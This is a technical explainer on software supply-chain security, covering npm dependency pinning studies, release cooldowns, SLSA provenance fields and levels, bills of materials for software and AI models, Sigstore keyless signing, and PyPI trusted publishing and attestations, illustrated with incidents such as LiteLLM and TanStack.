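Version pins hold back security fixes just as commit pins do, as with StarCoder's outdated version of Transformers. Floating dependencies pick up fixes automatically, along with any malicious release.

In *Pinning Is Futile*, He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025) measured both effects on npm. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that use npm, and made a copy of each with every direct dependency pinned. They then used an undocumented npm option to resolve the dependencies of the original and pinned versions as npm would have on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023. They did not update the pins during the simulation.

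| Average per project | As written | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Floating dependencies in the whole graph | 432 | 428 |
| Known vulnerable dependencies | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |

The projects with pins had 27% more vulnerable dependencies than the projects without pins, and almost as many floating ones. The main reason is that a project controls only its direct dependencies. The median GitHub repository in the sample had 11 direct dependencies and 150 transitive ones, and the developers of other packages set the version ranges for the transitive ones.

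He and colleagues then fitted a regression to see how the effect depends on size. Comparing a project with its pinned copy, the estimated change in the logarithm of the number of floating dependencies is

$\Delta = -0.519 + 0.084 \ln n$

where $n$ is the number of packages in the project's dependency graph. For a graph of 50 packages, pinning removes about 17% of the floating dependencies. The benefit shrinks as the graph grows and reaches zero at 498 packages by their calculation. Beyond that point, which 26% of the GitHub repositories had passed, pinning adds floating dependencies. At 2,000 packages the increase is about 13%.

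The increase comes from npm's ability to install several versions of one package. Suppose a project and one of its dependencies both use package X. If both allow a range of versions, npm can usually find one that suits them. If the project pins an exact version that its dependency does not allow, npm installs X twice, and each copy may bring floating dependencies of its own. Pip allows only one version of X, so the same pin would cause a conflict instead. He and colleagues expect pinning in such systems to bring little benefit and more conflicts, but not to increase the exposure.

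The study's title is broader than its result, which concerns direct dependencies. The study recommends that applications commit a lock file because it fixes the whole dependency graph, and 44% of the GitHub repositories in the sample did so. The simulation also overstates the drawbacks of careful pinning. It pinned each dependency to the oldest version in its range and left the pins unchanged for a year, whereas a developer who pins today would normally choose the version in use.

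A lock file protects the application whose developers wrote it, but a library cannot pass its lock file on to its users. In a simulation by He and colleagues of an npm network with about 1.57 million packages, an attack on one of the 1,000 most influential packages reached 1.93% of all downloads on average. If the maintainers of 100 well-chosen packages pinned their direct dependencies and reviewed every update, the average fell by 30%. If those packages could also pin their transitive dependencies for everyone downstream, which npm does not support, it fell by 76%. Both reductions are upper limits because they assume that reviewers catch every malicious update immediately.

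Later work has mostly confirmed that failing to update pins leaves software vulnerable. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) studied Java, where pinning is the convention, and found that 10% of library upgrades could have fixed vulnerabilities if the developers had used up-to-date pins when they published. It recommends pinning and updating often. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) still describes whether to pin or float dependencies as contested, and cites a study by Rahman and colleagues in which floating reduced the number of outdated and vulnerable dependencies.

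For an application, most of the conflict goes away if its developers lock everything, update the lock file regularly and apply the cooldown when they do so. Urgent fixes need an exception. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate skip the cooldown for security updates by default, but a pip user has to set it to zero days manually for that installation. These measures only help if someone reads the advisories and merges the proposed updates.

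### If everyone waits

Cooldowns depend on someone examining a release before the waiting period ends. The programmer Cal Paterson argued in April 2026 that relying on this is free-riding. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Paterson sees those who install immediately as unpaid testers whose misfortune protects everyone else. If they also waited, a malicious release might go undetected until the waiting period ended and then reach everyone at once.

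Woodruff replied that security companies, which earn money by finding malware first, do the detecting. In carlana's forum thread *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, he gave Trivy and LiteLLM as examples of attacks that scanning companies had found without victims. The evidence on LiteLLM is mixed. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* supports him, reporting that its scanner blocked the releases within seconds. But FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that PyPI received its first report only after 79 minutes, from FutureSearch itself. Trend Micro attributes the discovery to a bug in the malware that started processes endlessly and crashed the host machine. On that account, a victim raised the alarm, and the scanner's private finding had not yet protected the public.

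However, scanners can find malware before anyone installs it, because they can examine a file as soon as it appears. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), an automated detector tested on 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days found an average of 2.48 malicious packages and raised about two false alarms a day. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports 219 malicious packages that two vulnerability databases had missed, all of which PyPI's maintainers confirmed and removed. A universal three-day wait would give such tools time to check a release before it reached most users. But they would lose evidence from real use, such as the crash in the LiteLLM case, and an attacker could write malware that does nothing until the waiting period is over.

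Woodruff also thinks it is unrealistic to expect everyone to wait, since some people will always want the newest version. Paterson's alternative is an upload queue, in which the registry notifies a project's maintainers of each release and holds it for some days while scanners and volunteers examine it. Everyone would get the same protection without configuring anything, and a maintainer whose token had been stolen would have time to object. Woodruff agrees that queues would be better but doubts that registries could easily take instant publishing away from developers who are used to it. As of April 2026, PyPI had announced no plan for an upload queue.

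A queue would also need a way to release urgent security fixes without the usual delay. Readers of Brockmeier's article pointed out that attackers can now use language models to quickly turn a published fix into a working exploit, so a delay of several days could be dangerous. But if a maintainer can mark a release as urgent, so can someone who has stolen the maintainer's credentials. One reader suggested requiring a public vulnerability report with each urgent release, because attackers would not want to draw attention to their own upload. Another replied that anyone can file such a report.

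## Provenance records: writing down how an artifact was built

A digest in a lock file ties an installation to one particular file, but a user cannot tell from it whether LiteLLM's own pipeline built that file or an attacker uploaded it with a stolen token. To find out, the user needs a provenance record, which identifies the file by its digest and gives the platform that built it, the source commit and the build settings. The user can then check these details against what they expect of the package.

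### The in-toto statement

Provenance records for packages usually come in a common wrapper from in-toto, a framework for securing the steps of a software supply chain. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines four fields:

- `_type` identifies the version of the wrapper.
- `subject` lists the files that the statement is about, each with at least one digest and, optionally, a name.
- `predicateType` identifies the kind of statement.
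- `predicate` holds the content, in a layout that depends on the kind.

The predicate can be a build description, a code review or the result of a vulnerability scan. A signature on a bare file has no predicate to explain it, so the signer and the user have to agree beforehand on what the signature means.

A verifier matches a statement to a file by digest alone, so the match still holds if someone renames the wheel. The name in the statement isn't evidence of anything unless the verifier checks it too. For files on PyPI, PyPA's *Index hosted attestations* requires the name to be a valid wheel or source distribution filename and the digests to include SHA-256. If a statement gives several digests for one file, a single match is enough. A verifier who accepts both SHA-1 and SHA-256 therefore gets only SHA-1's protection when a statement lists both.

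PyPI accepts two kinds of statement. A publish attestation proves that a particular trusted publisher uploaded the package, while SLSA provenance traces the package to its source. PyPI is less strict about who signs SLSA provenance. According to PyPA's *Attestation internals*, any pipeline script in the project's repository may sign it, because many projects build in one script and publish from another. Users who care which script built the file have to check that themselves.

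### The fields of SLSA provenance

SLSA's format divides the predicate into `buildDefinition`, which describes the inputs, and `runDetails`, which describes one particular run.

| Field | What it contains | What a verifier does with it |
|---|---|---|
| `buildType` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the parameters | Checks that it is the expected kind |
| `externalParameters` | Settings that a user of the platform controls, such as the repository, the tag and the pipeline script | Checks every one and should reject any it does not recognise |
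| `internalParameters` | Settings that the platform chose | Nothing, since it already trusts the platform |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Files that the build fetched, with digests | Checks the source commit, and others if listed |
| `builder.id` | The build platform, including the people and organisations that run it | Checks that it trusts this platform and that the right party signed |
| `metadata` | An identifier for the run, with start and finish times | Uses it to find logs |
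| `byproducts` | Logs and similar files | Uses them when investigating an incident |

The check on external parameters matters because anyone who can start a build can set them. Without the check, an attacker might build the right repository from their own branch and get a genuine record.

SLSA treats the repository and the tag as parameters and the commit behind the tag as a dependency, so the commit hash appears under `resolvedDependencies` rather than in a dedicated source field. If somebody later moves the tag, the record still shows which commit the tag pointed to when the build started.

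The builder and the signer are separate because one organisation can sign for several platforms. A verifier should accept only specific pairs of builder and signer. For example, GitHub can sign for GitHub Actions but not for Google Cloud Build.

### A record for a wheel with GPU code

Here is a record for an invented package, fastkernels 0.4.0, which contains C++ and CUDA code. Real records are in JSON and use web addresses where this one has plain names.

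```
_type:  in-toto Statement v1
subject:
  name:    fastkernels-0.4.0-cp312-cp312-manylinux_2_28_x86_64.whl
  digest:  sha256 5f1c09ab…
predicateType:  SLSA provenance v1
predicate:
  buildDefinition:
    buildType:  GitHub Actions workflow v1
    externalParameters:
      repository:  example-lab/fastkernels
      ref:         refs/tags/v0.4.0
      path:        .github/workflows/release.yml
    resolvedDependencies:
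      uri:     example-lab/fastkernels@refs/tags/v0.4.0
      digest:  gitCommit 8c41d07e…
  runDetails:
    builder.id:    GitHub-hosted machine
    invocationId:  run 1183, attempt 1
```

The commit hash fixes the source code and also the release script, which is a file in the same commit. But the build used many other inputs, and a typical GitHub record omits them:

| Input to the build | What the record contains | What can change unnoticed |
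|---|---|---|
| Operating system image | Only that GitHub hosted the machine | GitHub updates its images regularly |
| Base container image | Nothing | The image behind a tag such as `latest` |
| C++ compiler | Nothing | The machine code it generates |
| CUDA toolkit, including the GPU compiler | Nothing | The GPU code, and which GPUs can run it |
| Build tools and PyTorch headers that pip installs | Nothing | The version, if the project gives a range |
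| Actions that the script calls | Nothing beyond the script's text | The commit behind each tag |
| Files that the script downloads | Nothing | The whole file |

A record with these gaps still meets the specification. SLSA recommends listing everything the build fetches, including any archive that a downloaded script fetches, but treats completeness as "best effort" at every current level. The build platform can attest to the source it fetched itself, but it usually does not track what the project's own commands download afterwards.

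The malicious Trivy 0.69.4 illustrates this gap. Its release script fetched source files through an imposter commit, so a standard record would have named a commit in Trivy's repository even though the compiled code came from elsewhere.

A project can pin many of the build inputs missing from its provenance record by specifying them in the repository. If the release script gives the digest of a container image holding the compiler and the CUDA toolkit, and a lock file covers the build tools, then the commit hash in the record also pins all of these. The record still does not list the compiler version, so anyone who wants to know it has to read the script at that commit.

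### The commit that started the build

Even the source commit, the most useful entry in the record, can be the wrong one to build. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich, White et al., 2026) gives an example from rebuilding popular PyPI packages from source. The signed provenance for version 1.5.2 of freezegun, a Python library for simulating a different time in tests, pointed to commit da2885d. A rebuilding tool called macaron fetched that commit and built it without errors, but the result was freezegun 1.5.1.

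Commit da2885d triggered the release pipeline, but its files still listed the version as 1.5.1. A later commit changed the version to 1.5.2, and the published wheel came from that later state. Another tool, oss-rebuild, followed the 1.5.2 tag and picked the right commit.

The record correctly identified the commit that started the run, but a user who assumed the wheel was built from exactly that commit was misled. The movable tag pointed to the wheel's source more accurately than the signed record did, which complicates the usual advice to prefer hashes to tags. Only a version number differed here, but a pipeline can change any file after the commit that triggers it. Dietrich and colleagues did not see the mismatch as a sign of an attack. They recommend reading the attested commit together with the recorded build steps and the published wheel. Macaron's developers have since fixed the tool.

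The two tools chose different commits for 77 of the 5,066 releases that both could rebuild, though not always for this reason. A project can avoid the freezegun problem by committing the new version number first and starting the pipeline from that commit.

### What the build levels demand

SLSA grades build platforms by how hard it would be to falsify a provenance record. It released the current version of its specification, 1.2, in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). The specification has two tracks, one for builds and one for source code, each with its own levels.

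| Build level | What the build machine must do | What a forger would need |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Generate a record automatically, which may be unsigned | A text editor |
| 2 | Run on a hosted platform, which generates and signs the record itself | A deliberate attack, possibly an easy one |
| 3 | Also isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the project's build commands | A weakness in the platform that most attackers could not exploit |

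Level 1 is mainly useful against mistakes, such as a release built from a commit that nobody pushed to the public repository. A build on an ordinary workstation can meet it.

At Level 2, the record must come from the platform's control plane, the part that starts builds and that users cannot change. However, the build itself may supply the digests of its output files and, at this level, the list of dependencies. The platform needs some protection against tampering by users, but SLSA sets no minimum strength for it. Level 2 would still have exposed the LiteLLM uploads of March 2026 if the project had published records for earlier releases and users had known to expect them, because a stolen PyPI token is not enough to obtain a record from the project's build platform.

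Level 3 concerns attackers who get code into the build. Each build must start in a fresh environment, and concurrent builds must not be able to influence one another. No build may put false entries into a cache that another build uses. In May 2026 attackers poisoned a cache this way at the JavaScript project TanStack, and SLSA counted 84 malicious package files with accurate provenance.

GitHub rates its attestations at Level 2 by default. Projects can reach Level 3 by building in a reusable workflow, which separates the build from the pipeline that calls it. Users then have to trust whoever controls the shared workflow instead of each project's developers.

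GPU projects often attach their own machines to a hosted service because their builds are long. The SLSA level then depends on which machine generates the provenance record. If the hosted service generates it without relying on anything from the project's machine, SLSA's requirements don't apply to the project's machine. If the project's machine generates the record, all the requirements apply to it. If the two share the work, the requirements apply to both.

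An SLSA Level 3 build may use the network and may run its compilation on an outside machine. The first draft of SLSA had a Level 4 that required pinned dependencies, a build with no extraneous inputs, a full list of dependencies and a reproducible result. Version 1.0 dropped that level, and a future version may bring some of it back.

A SLSA level also covers only one build, so a Level 3 wheel can depend on packages with no provenance. This is deliberate, because otherwise a project could not reach a level until all its dependencies had.

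### The Source Track

Build provenance starts at the commit and gives no evidence of how the commit came about. SLSA illustrates the danger with SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency project where a contractor with repository access pushed a commit that redirected funds to himself. Under the Source Track, new in SLSA version 1.2, the site that hosts the repository is expected to provide evidence about each commit.

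- Level 1 requires a version control system such as Git.
- Level 2 requires a continuous history that nobody can rewrite, and a record of each change to a branch, made at the time, with who made it.
- Level 3 requires the site to enforce the project's own rules continuously, for example that every commit on the main branch passes the tests.
- Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch. If the author is one of them, one reviewer is enough.

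The history rules forbid moving a release tag, as the attacker did with trivy-action, or deleting one. They also require a technical block on force pushes to branches.

The continuity requirement is meant to stop people from temporarily switching a rule off. If a project suspends mandatory review and later restores it, the project can claim that control only from the next commit onward. Joining the track likewise gives no assurance about earlier commits.

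SLSA's review requirement applies to the final version of a change, so edits made during review also need approval. However, a project can exempt trusted robots such as Dependabot, and SLSA accepts pseudonymous contributors. The requirement therefore depends on how carefully a project decides whom to trust, and a patient attacker could try to become trusted under two names.

SLSA lets each hosting site choose the detailed format of its source records and standardises only a signed summary giving the level of a commit. A commit without a summary counts as Level 0. A user can require both a source summary and build provenance, which together cover the steps from review to finished file.

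According to SLSA's *Current activities*, two more tracks are in draft. One would check the state of the build machine at the hardware level. The other covers dependencies because, according to SLSA's *Dependency Track*, most open-source projects do not yet publish SLSA attestations, so users cannot follow the records from package to package. Under the draft in SLSA's *Dependency Provenance*, the organisation that takes in a package would write its own record of where the package came from, whether the digest matched and whether the original publisher had offered any provenance.

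### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components in a piece of software. In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration set seven minimum fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, other unique identifiers, its dependency relationships, the author of the SBOM and the time it was written. It recommended but did not require a digest for each component. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX.

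On 24 March 2026, a company with an SBOM for each of its services could have searched them for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8. Provenance would have helped it check whether LiteLLM's pipeline had built those files. The two records also differ in content. A compiler belongs in the provenance because it is an input to the build, although it leaves no component in the wheel, while a C library that the build copies into the wheel belongs in the SBOM. According to SLSA, provenance need not give a dependency's version or licence, which are the main things people look for in an SBOM. An SBOM can also have its own provenance, which can show which tool generated it and from what.

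Tools that generate SBOMs are unreliable. Yu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Correctness of Metadata-based SBOM Generation*, ran four popular generators on 7,876 open-source projects in nine programming languages. The tools disagreed with one another, and all four missed dependencies. The study also showed that an attacker can write a project's dependency files so that a generator misses a package that the installer will install.

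Such tools work from files that list dependencies, but machine-learning repositories often lack these files or leave out the versions. Syft, one of the four, by default skips any package that a Python requirements file lists without an exact version. Compiled wheels are also a problem because their declared dependencies do not include the C libraries inside them. Since 2025 a Python standard, PEP 770, has let wheels include SBOMs in their metadata folder, so whoever copies a library into a wheel can record it there.

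### Bills of materials for AI models

Both formats now cover models and datasets. CycloneDX has included machine-learning models since version 1.5 in 2023, under the name ML-BOM, and SPDX 3.0 added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. Besides the ordinary fields, such as name, version, supplier, licence and digest, they have room for the following:

| Subject | CycloneDX ML-BOM | SPDX AI and Dataset profiles |
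|---|---|---|
| Kind of model | Task, architecture, learning method | Type of model, field of use, degree of autonomy |
| Training | Datasets | Datasets, hyperparameters, preprocessing |
| Evaluation | Performance metrics | Metrics and decision thresholds |
| Risks | Limitations, ethical considerations, fairness | Limitations, safety risk, use of sensitive personal data |
| Energy | Consumption at each stage of the model's life | Consumption for training, fine-tuning and use |

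Nearly all model-specific fields are optional, so a valid ML-BOM can contain almost no information about the model. The producer also has to supply most of the content, since a scanner cannot recover the training data from the model's weights.

Such inventories are likely to be about as complete as model cards, the descriptions that developers publish with their models, because the two cover much the same ground. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face and found that developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. An inventory generated by copying entries from model cards will have the same gaps.

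One remedy is to mark how each entry was obtained. Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, describes kBs-aibom, a tool that inventories running AI services and separates what somebody declared from what the tool inferred and what it could not determine. Each entry also points to its evidence. A user who has the model file can check its digest and usually its architecture, but must rely on the producer for the list of training datasets unless the training run produced its own record.

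## Signing packages and checking the signatures

Anyone can write a provenance record in a text editor, so its value depends on the signature. Traditionally, a developer creates a long-lived key pair, publishes the public key and signs software with the private key. Developers lose private keys, and a thief who copies one can sign as the developer until somebody notices. Users also have to find the right public key, and many never check the signature at all.

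### PyPI's experience with PGP

Until May 2023, PyPI accepted signatures made with PGP, a signing and encryption standard from the 1990s. In the preceding three years, developers had uploaded about 50,000 of them, using 1,069 keys. In *Removing PGP from PyPI*, Stufft (2023) reported that about 30% of the keys were missing from the major public key servers. Nearly half of the rest had expired or had no valid link to an owner. That left about 385 keys (36%) that a user could meaningfully check. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that period.

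PyPI may have caused some of the low use. In the forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, a participant pointed out that PyPI's administrators had talked for years about dropping the signatures, which discouraged projects from using them. But this does not explain why users could not check most of the keys. Python's *PEP 740*, the standard for the signatures that PyPI accepts today, faults the old system because users depended on outside servers to find keys, and because a PGP signature typically covered only the file, with no signed information about its origin.

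### How Sigstore signs a file

Sigstore is a free public service that lets developers sign packages without storing a key. It relies on identity providers, which confirm who a person or program is. A person can use Google, Microsoft or GitHub, and a build pipeline usually uses the platform it runs on.

Take fastkernels, the invented package from the provenance example, whose release pipeline runs on GitHub Actions. Sigstore's *Threat Model* and its documentation on keyless signing describe these steps:

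1. Sigstore's client program creates a new key pair in the build machine's memory.
2. The pipeline asks GitHub for an identity token, a short text that GitHub signs and that names the repository, the pipeline script and the tag or branch.
3. The client sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. A certificate authority signs statements, called certificates, that a public key belongs to a particular identity.
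4. Fulcio checks GitHub's signature on the token, enters the new certificate in a public log and returns it to the client. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
5. The client signs the wheel's digest, or an attestation that contains the digest, with the private key.
6. The client sends the digest, the signature and the certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor returns a signed receipt with the time of entry.
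7. The client deletes the private key.

Someone who breaks into the project a week after signing will find no signing key to steal. The signature can still be checked years later, because the receipt shows that the pipeline signed the file during the ten minutes the certificate was valid.

### What the transparency log adds

Rekor adds entries but is not supposed to change or remove them. It arranges them in a hash tree, much as Git does with files. It hashes each entry, then combines the digests in pairs,

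$h = H(h_{\text{left}},\ h_{\text{right}})$

and repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. Changing an old entry would change the root. To prove that an entry is in the log, Rekor sends the neighbouring digest at each level of the tree, which for a log of a billion entries means only 30 digests. The user combines them and compares the result with the root that Rekor has signed.

A dishonest operator could still show different logs to different people. To catch this, independent monitors fetch the root at intervals, check that each new version of the log contains the previous one, and compare roots with one another.

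The log does not prevent anyone from misusing an identity, but it leaves a public trace. If someone signs a file as the fastkernels project, the project's developers can find the entry and see that they never ran that job, but they have to look for it. Sigstore's rekor-monitor program watches the log for a given identity, but according to its documentation it matches only exact names.

### The checker's steps

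A user normally checks a signature with a program such as cosign, Sigstore's command-line client. The steps are:

1. Get the public keys of Fulcio and Rekor from a source that does not depend on those two servers. Sigstore distributes them through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for secure software updates.
2. Check that Fulcio signed the certificate and entered it in its log.
3. Compare the identity provider and the identity in the certificate with the expected ones.
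4. Compute the file's digest and check the signature with the public key in the certificate.
5. Check Rekor's receipt to confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid, and that the entry is in the log.

If the signature covers an attestation, the user must also match the digest in it to the file and read the contents.

A program can do every step automatically except the third, where the user must supply the expected identity, so that step is the easiest to skip. According to Sigstore's guide for end users, the user needs to know only which Sigstore instance should have issued the certificate, and which identity provider and identity to expect.

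### A valid signature from the wrong repository

Suppose a user finds a Sigstore-signed copy of fastkernels 0.4.0 on a download site. The user knows the real project is example-lab/fastkernels on GitHub, but the certificate names fastkernels-dev/fastkernels.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fulcio signed the certificate and logged it | Passes |
| The signature matches the wheel's digest | Passes |
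| The pipeline signed while the certificate was valid | Passes |
| The identity provider is GitHub Actions | Passes |
| The repository is example-lab/fastkernels | Fails |

The user should refuse the file. The signature is genuine, but it proves only that fastkernels-dev signed the wheel. Anyone can open a GitHub account, copy a public repository and run its release pipeline, and Fulcio will issue them a certificate for their own copy.

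Cosign lets the user give a pattern instead of an exact identity, but a loose pattern can accept signatures from the wrong source. A pattern that accepts every repository beginning with "example-lab" would also accept "example-lab-tools", which may belong to a stranger. The pattern should include the slash after the owner's name.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, shows why the identity matters. He reconstructed 12 attacks with stolen credentials, which had produced 41 malicious releases on npm and PyPI, and applied a rule from the JavaScript installer pnpm that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. The rule caught 17 of the 41. But it doesn't check whose evidence a release has, and the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 past it. For 13 of those, provenance from their own repository would have been enough.

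Users find this part difficult. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 3,900 GitHub issues from five signing systems, including Sigstore. The most common complaints were about command-line tools, policy settings and verification. The study shows that the difficulty has moved from managing keys to specifying which signer to accept. It cannot show how many users skip verification, because people who never try to verify signatures don't file such issues.

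### Finding out which identity to expect

The best source for a signer's identity is the project itself. Sigstore's *The Importance of Verification* advises projects to publish this identity in a place that only trusted people can edit. For example, the Python Software Foundation publishes a table with the release manager's email address and identity provider for each signed release of the main Python interpreter.

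If a project doesn't publish the identity it signs with, a user can record the identity behind the first release they install and compare later ones with it. This doesn't protect them if the first release was malicious. It can also raise many false alarms, because a GitHub certificate includes the tag or branch, which often changes with every release. Santos-Grueiro examined 165 packages with at least two Sigstore-signed releases. Comparing the full identity raised an alert for 75.8% of them, and ignoring the tag or branch reduced this to 13.9%. He recommends requiring the same repository and pipeline script, accepting any tag, and keeping branch names for projects that sign from maintenance branches.

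### Trusted publishing

PyPI's trusted publishing uses the same identity tokens to replace the stored API token. A maintainer registers the project's repository and pipeline script with PyPI. When the pipeline publishes a release, it gets an identity token from GitHub and sends it to PyPI. If GitHub's signature is valid and the token matches the registration, PyPI returns an API token that expires after 15 minutes.

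Publishing through a pipeline protects a project against stolen API tokens only if its maintainers delete the old ones. Ultralytics, a computer-vision library, was already publishing this way in December 2024, when an attacker uploaded two malicious releases with an API token that the project had not revoked. npm and crates.io, the Rust registry, let a project refuse such tokens altogether. According to Santos-Grueiro, that setting would have stopped the 20 malicious releases in his set that attackers published with a stolen token alone, but none of the 21 that came from a hijacked account, since someone who controls the account can change the settings.

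In October 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reported that anyone who claimed an abandoned GitHub repository name could have published to the packages registered to it. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that npm had tied each trusted-publishing registration to the repository's name instead of its permanent ID. A registration now expires after 48 hours unless npm has validated it. Checking only the repository name in a signing certificate has the same weakness. Fulcio's certificates for GitHub pipelines also include the repository's ID, which does not pass to the next owner of the name.

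### PyPI's digital attestations

Trusted publishing alone gives the public nothing to check. PyPI receives the identity token but cannot publish it, because anyone who copied it before it expired could try to use it. Attestations under PEP 740, which PyPI has accepted since November 2024, provide a public record to check. The pipeline uses its identity token to get a Fulcio certificate, signs an attestation for each file and uploads it with the file. PyPI checks the attestation against the registered publisher before accepting it.

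Projects that already use trusted publishing through the standard GitHub action automatically get a publish attestation rather than SLSA provenance. The attestation's statement contains little beyond the file's name and digest. The repository, script and commit that PyPI displays for the Transformers wheel come from the signing certificate.

| Mechanism | Who can check it | What it proves | What it leaves open |
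|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing | PyPI | The registered pipeline uploaded the file | Everything, for an outside user |
| Publish attestation | Anyone | A pipeline with this identity published a file with this digest | Whether that pipeline also built the file |
| SLSA provenance | Anyone | The build platform recorded this source and these settings | Inputs missing from the record |

A pipeline can publish a wheel that it downloaded from elsewhere, and the publish attestation will still be valid. An attacker who controls the real pipeline can also produce valid signatures.

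Santos-Grueiro's 12 incidents confirm that a missing attestation is informative only if the project normally provides one. The pnpm rule flagged malicious releases in five of them, the only five in which the package had earlier releases with provenance or attestations. LiteLLM had no such releases before March 2026.

Since November 2026, PyPI has shown this history to users in a security tab on each project page, which lists the attestations for every file. PyPI also displays a warning if a project's provenance changes or disappears (PyPI, 2026). It introduced the tab after research with users. *Clearer Security Signals* (OpenSSF, 2026), written by two people who worked on the project, reports that an attestation meant little to many users without an explanation, and that most cared first about whether a package was useful.

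Some warnings about missing attestations will be false alarms. Santos-Grueiro found that 19 of 188 packages on various registries that had published a stable release with provenance or an attestation later published a stable release without it. LiteLLM adopted attestations after the attack, yet 56 of its legitimate releases in the following 90 days lacked them.

### How many packages have signatures

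When PyPI launched attestations, Sigstore announced that there were 20,000 of them and that just over 5% of the 360 most-downloaded projects were using them. PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects had set up trusted publishing by the end of 2025. That year, trusted publishers uploaded more than 20% of all files, and 17% of all files had an attestation. These figures imply that at least 660,000 of the more than 3.9 million files uploaded had an attestation, as did up to 85% of the files from trusted publishers.

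Santos-Grueiro provides more recent figures, from September and October 2026, for a sample of 815 packages from five registries. Each package had at least four releases since April 2024.

| Registry | Evidence on at least one release |
|---|---|
| npm | Sigstore-signed provenance: 43% of packages |
| PyPI | Attestation: 40% of packages |
| Maven Central (Java) | PGP signature: 99% of packages |
| crates.io (Rust) | Record of trusted publishing, without an attestation: 13% of packages |

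He also checked for Sigstore signatures and found them on 5.9% of releases on RubyGems, the Ruby registry, and 0.1% on Maven Central.

The 40% for PyPI is much higher than the 17% for 2025 because a package counts if even one release has an attestation, and because the sample leaves out packages that rarely publish. Only 168 of the sampled packages came from PyPI, so the 40% is imprecise. On npm, 51% of popular packages had provenance, compared with 26% of randomly chosen ones. In checks of up to ten files per release, only one of the 3,656 attested PyPI releases had a file without an attestation.

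Among machine-learning packages, Transformers 5.8.0 has attestations, and Ultralytics had them before its 2024 incident. LiteLLM was one of the largest packages without them until the attack. Trail of Bits, the security company that helped build attestations, keeps a public list, *Are we PEP 740 yet?*, that shows which of the 360 most-downloaded packages have an attestation for their latest release.

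Maven Central reaches 99% because it rejects any file without a PGP signature. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024), which compared Maven, PyPI, the container registry Docker Hub and Hugging Face, also found that requiring signatures increased their number, while good tools improved their quality. News of attacks and new technical standards had much less effect. Developers who had started signing tended to continue, so the main difficulty was getting them to start. PyPI doesn't require attestations, but its standard publishing tool creates them by default.

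### Dependence on Sigstore and GitHub

The main objection to Sigstore is that so many projects depend on the same few services. According to its own threat model, an attacker who took over Fulcio could issue a certificate in any name and the user's checks would pass, while one who took over an identity provider could sign as any project that uses it. Santos-Grueiro found that nearly all the Sigstore identities in his samples came from GitHub Actions. Someone who hijacks a single account can sign anything that account is allowed to sign, and Sigstore cannot check whether the account has two-factor authentication.

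Sigstore is designed to detect a compromise and recover from it. False certificates appear in Fulcio's public log, where monitors and the real owners of the identities can find them. Holders in different organisations and places keep the root keys offline. Several of them, for example three out of five, must act together to replace a compromised key, and they can revoke it from a given date so that earlier signatures stay valid. An organisation that does not want to depend on the public service can run its own Sigstore servers.

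A project that already keeps its source code on GitHub takes on little extra dependence, because GitHub could alter the code anyway. The added dependence is greater for projects hosted elsewhere. PyPI also accepts trusted publishers on GitLab, Google Cloud and ActiveState, but a project on a small independent host may have to move its release pipeline to produce attestations.

*No, not RSA-2048*, published by the software security company Chainguard on 3 December 2026, describes an error in how Sigstore handled certain invalid public keys and timestamps. A stolen identity token should allow signing for no more than about ten minutes, but the error would have let a thief keep producing valid signatures indefinitely. It affected Sigstore's software in Go, Rust and Python. Chainguard reported it on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for all three the same day. Users are protected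 only once they have updated the software they use to check signatures.

### Names in a public log

The log is public and permanent. If a developer signs with a personal account, the certificate usually contains their email address, and anyone can look up what they signed and when. Signing from a pipeline avoids this for open-source projects because the certificate names the repository instead. A company that signed from a private repository would still reveal the repository's name and how often it publishes. GitHub therefore uses a separate Sigstore instance without a public log for private repositories, so outsiders cannot audit those signatures.

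In 2023 Merrill, Newman and colleagues proposed Speranza, a design that keeps the log public but hides signers' names. The certificate contains a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the signer's identity without revealing it. The signer proves mathematically that this identity is the one the registry has approved for the package. Users learn that an approved person signed the file but not who, so they have to trust the registry's list of approved signers instead of checking the name themselves.

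## When attackers take over the real release pipeline

Checking who signed a file exposes an attacker who uses a stolen token or a copy of the repository, but not one who gets the real pipeline to build a malicious file. In that case, the signature is valid and the certificate is accurate, because the usual script in the usual repository produced the file.

Attackers took over the release pipelines at Ultralytics and TanStack by planting files that the release run later picked up, while the source code stayed clean. At LiteLLM, in October 2026, the attacker changed where the pipeline got its source. Nobody has yet explained how someone published malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework a month later.

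### Ultralytics, December 2024

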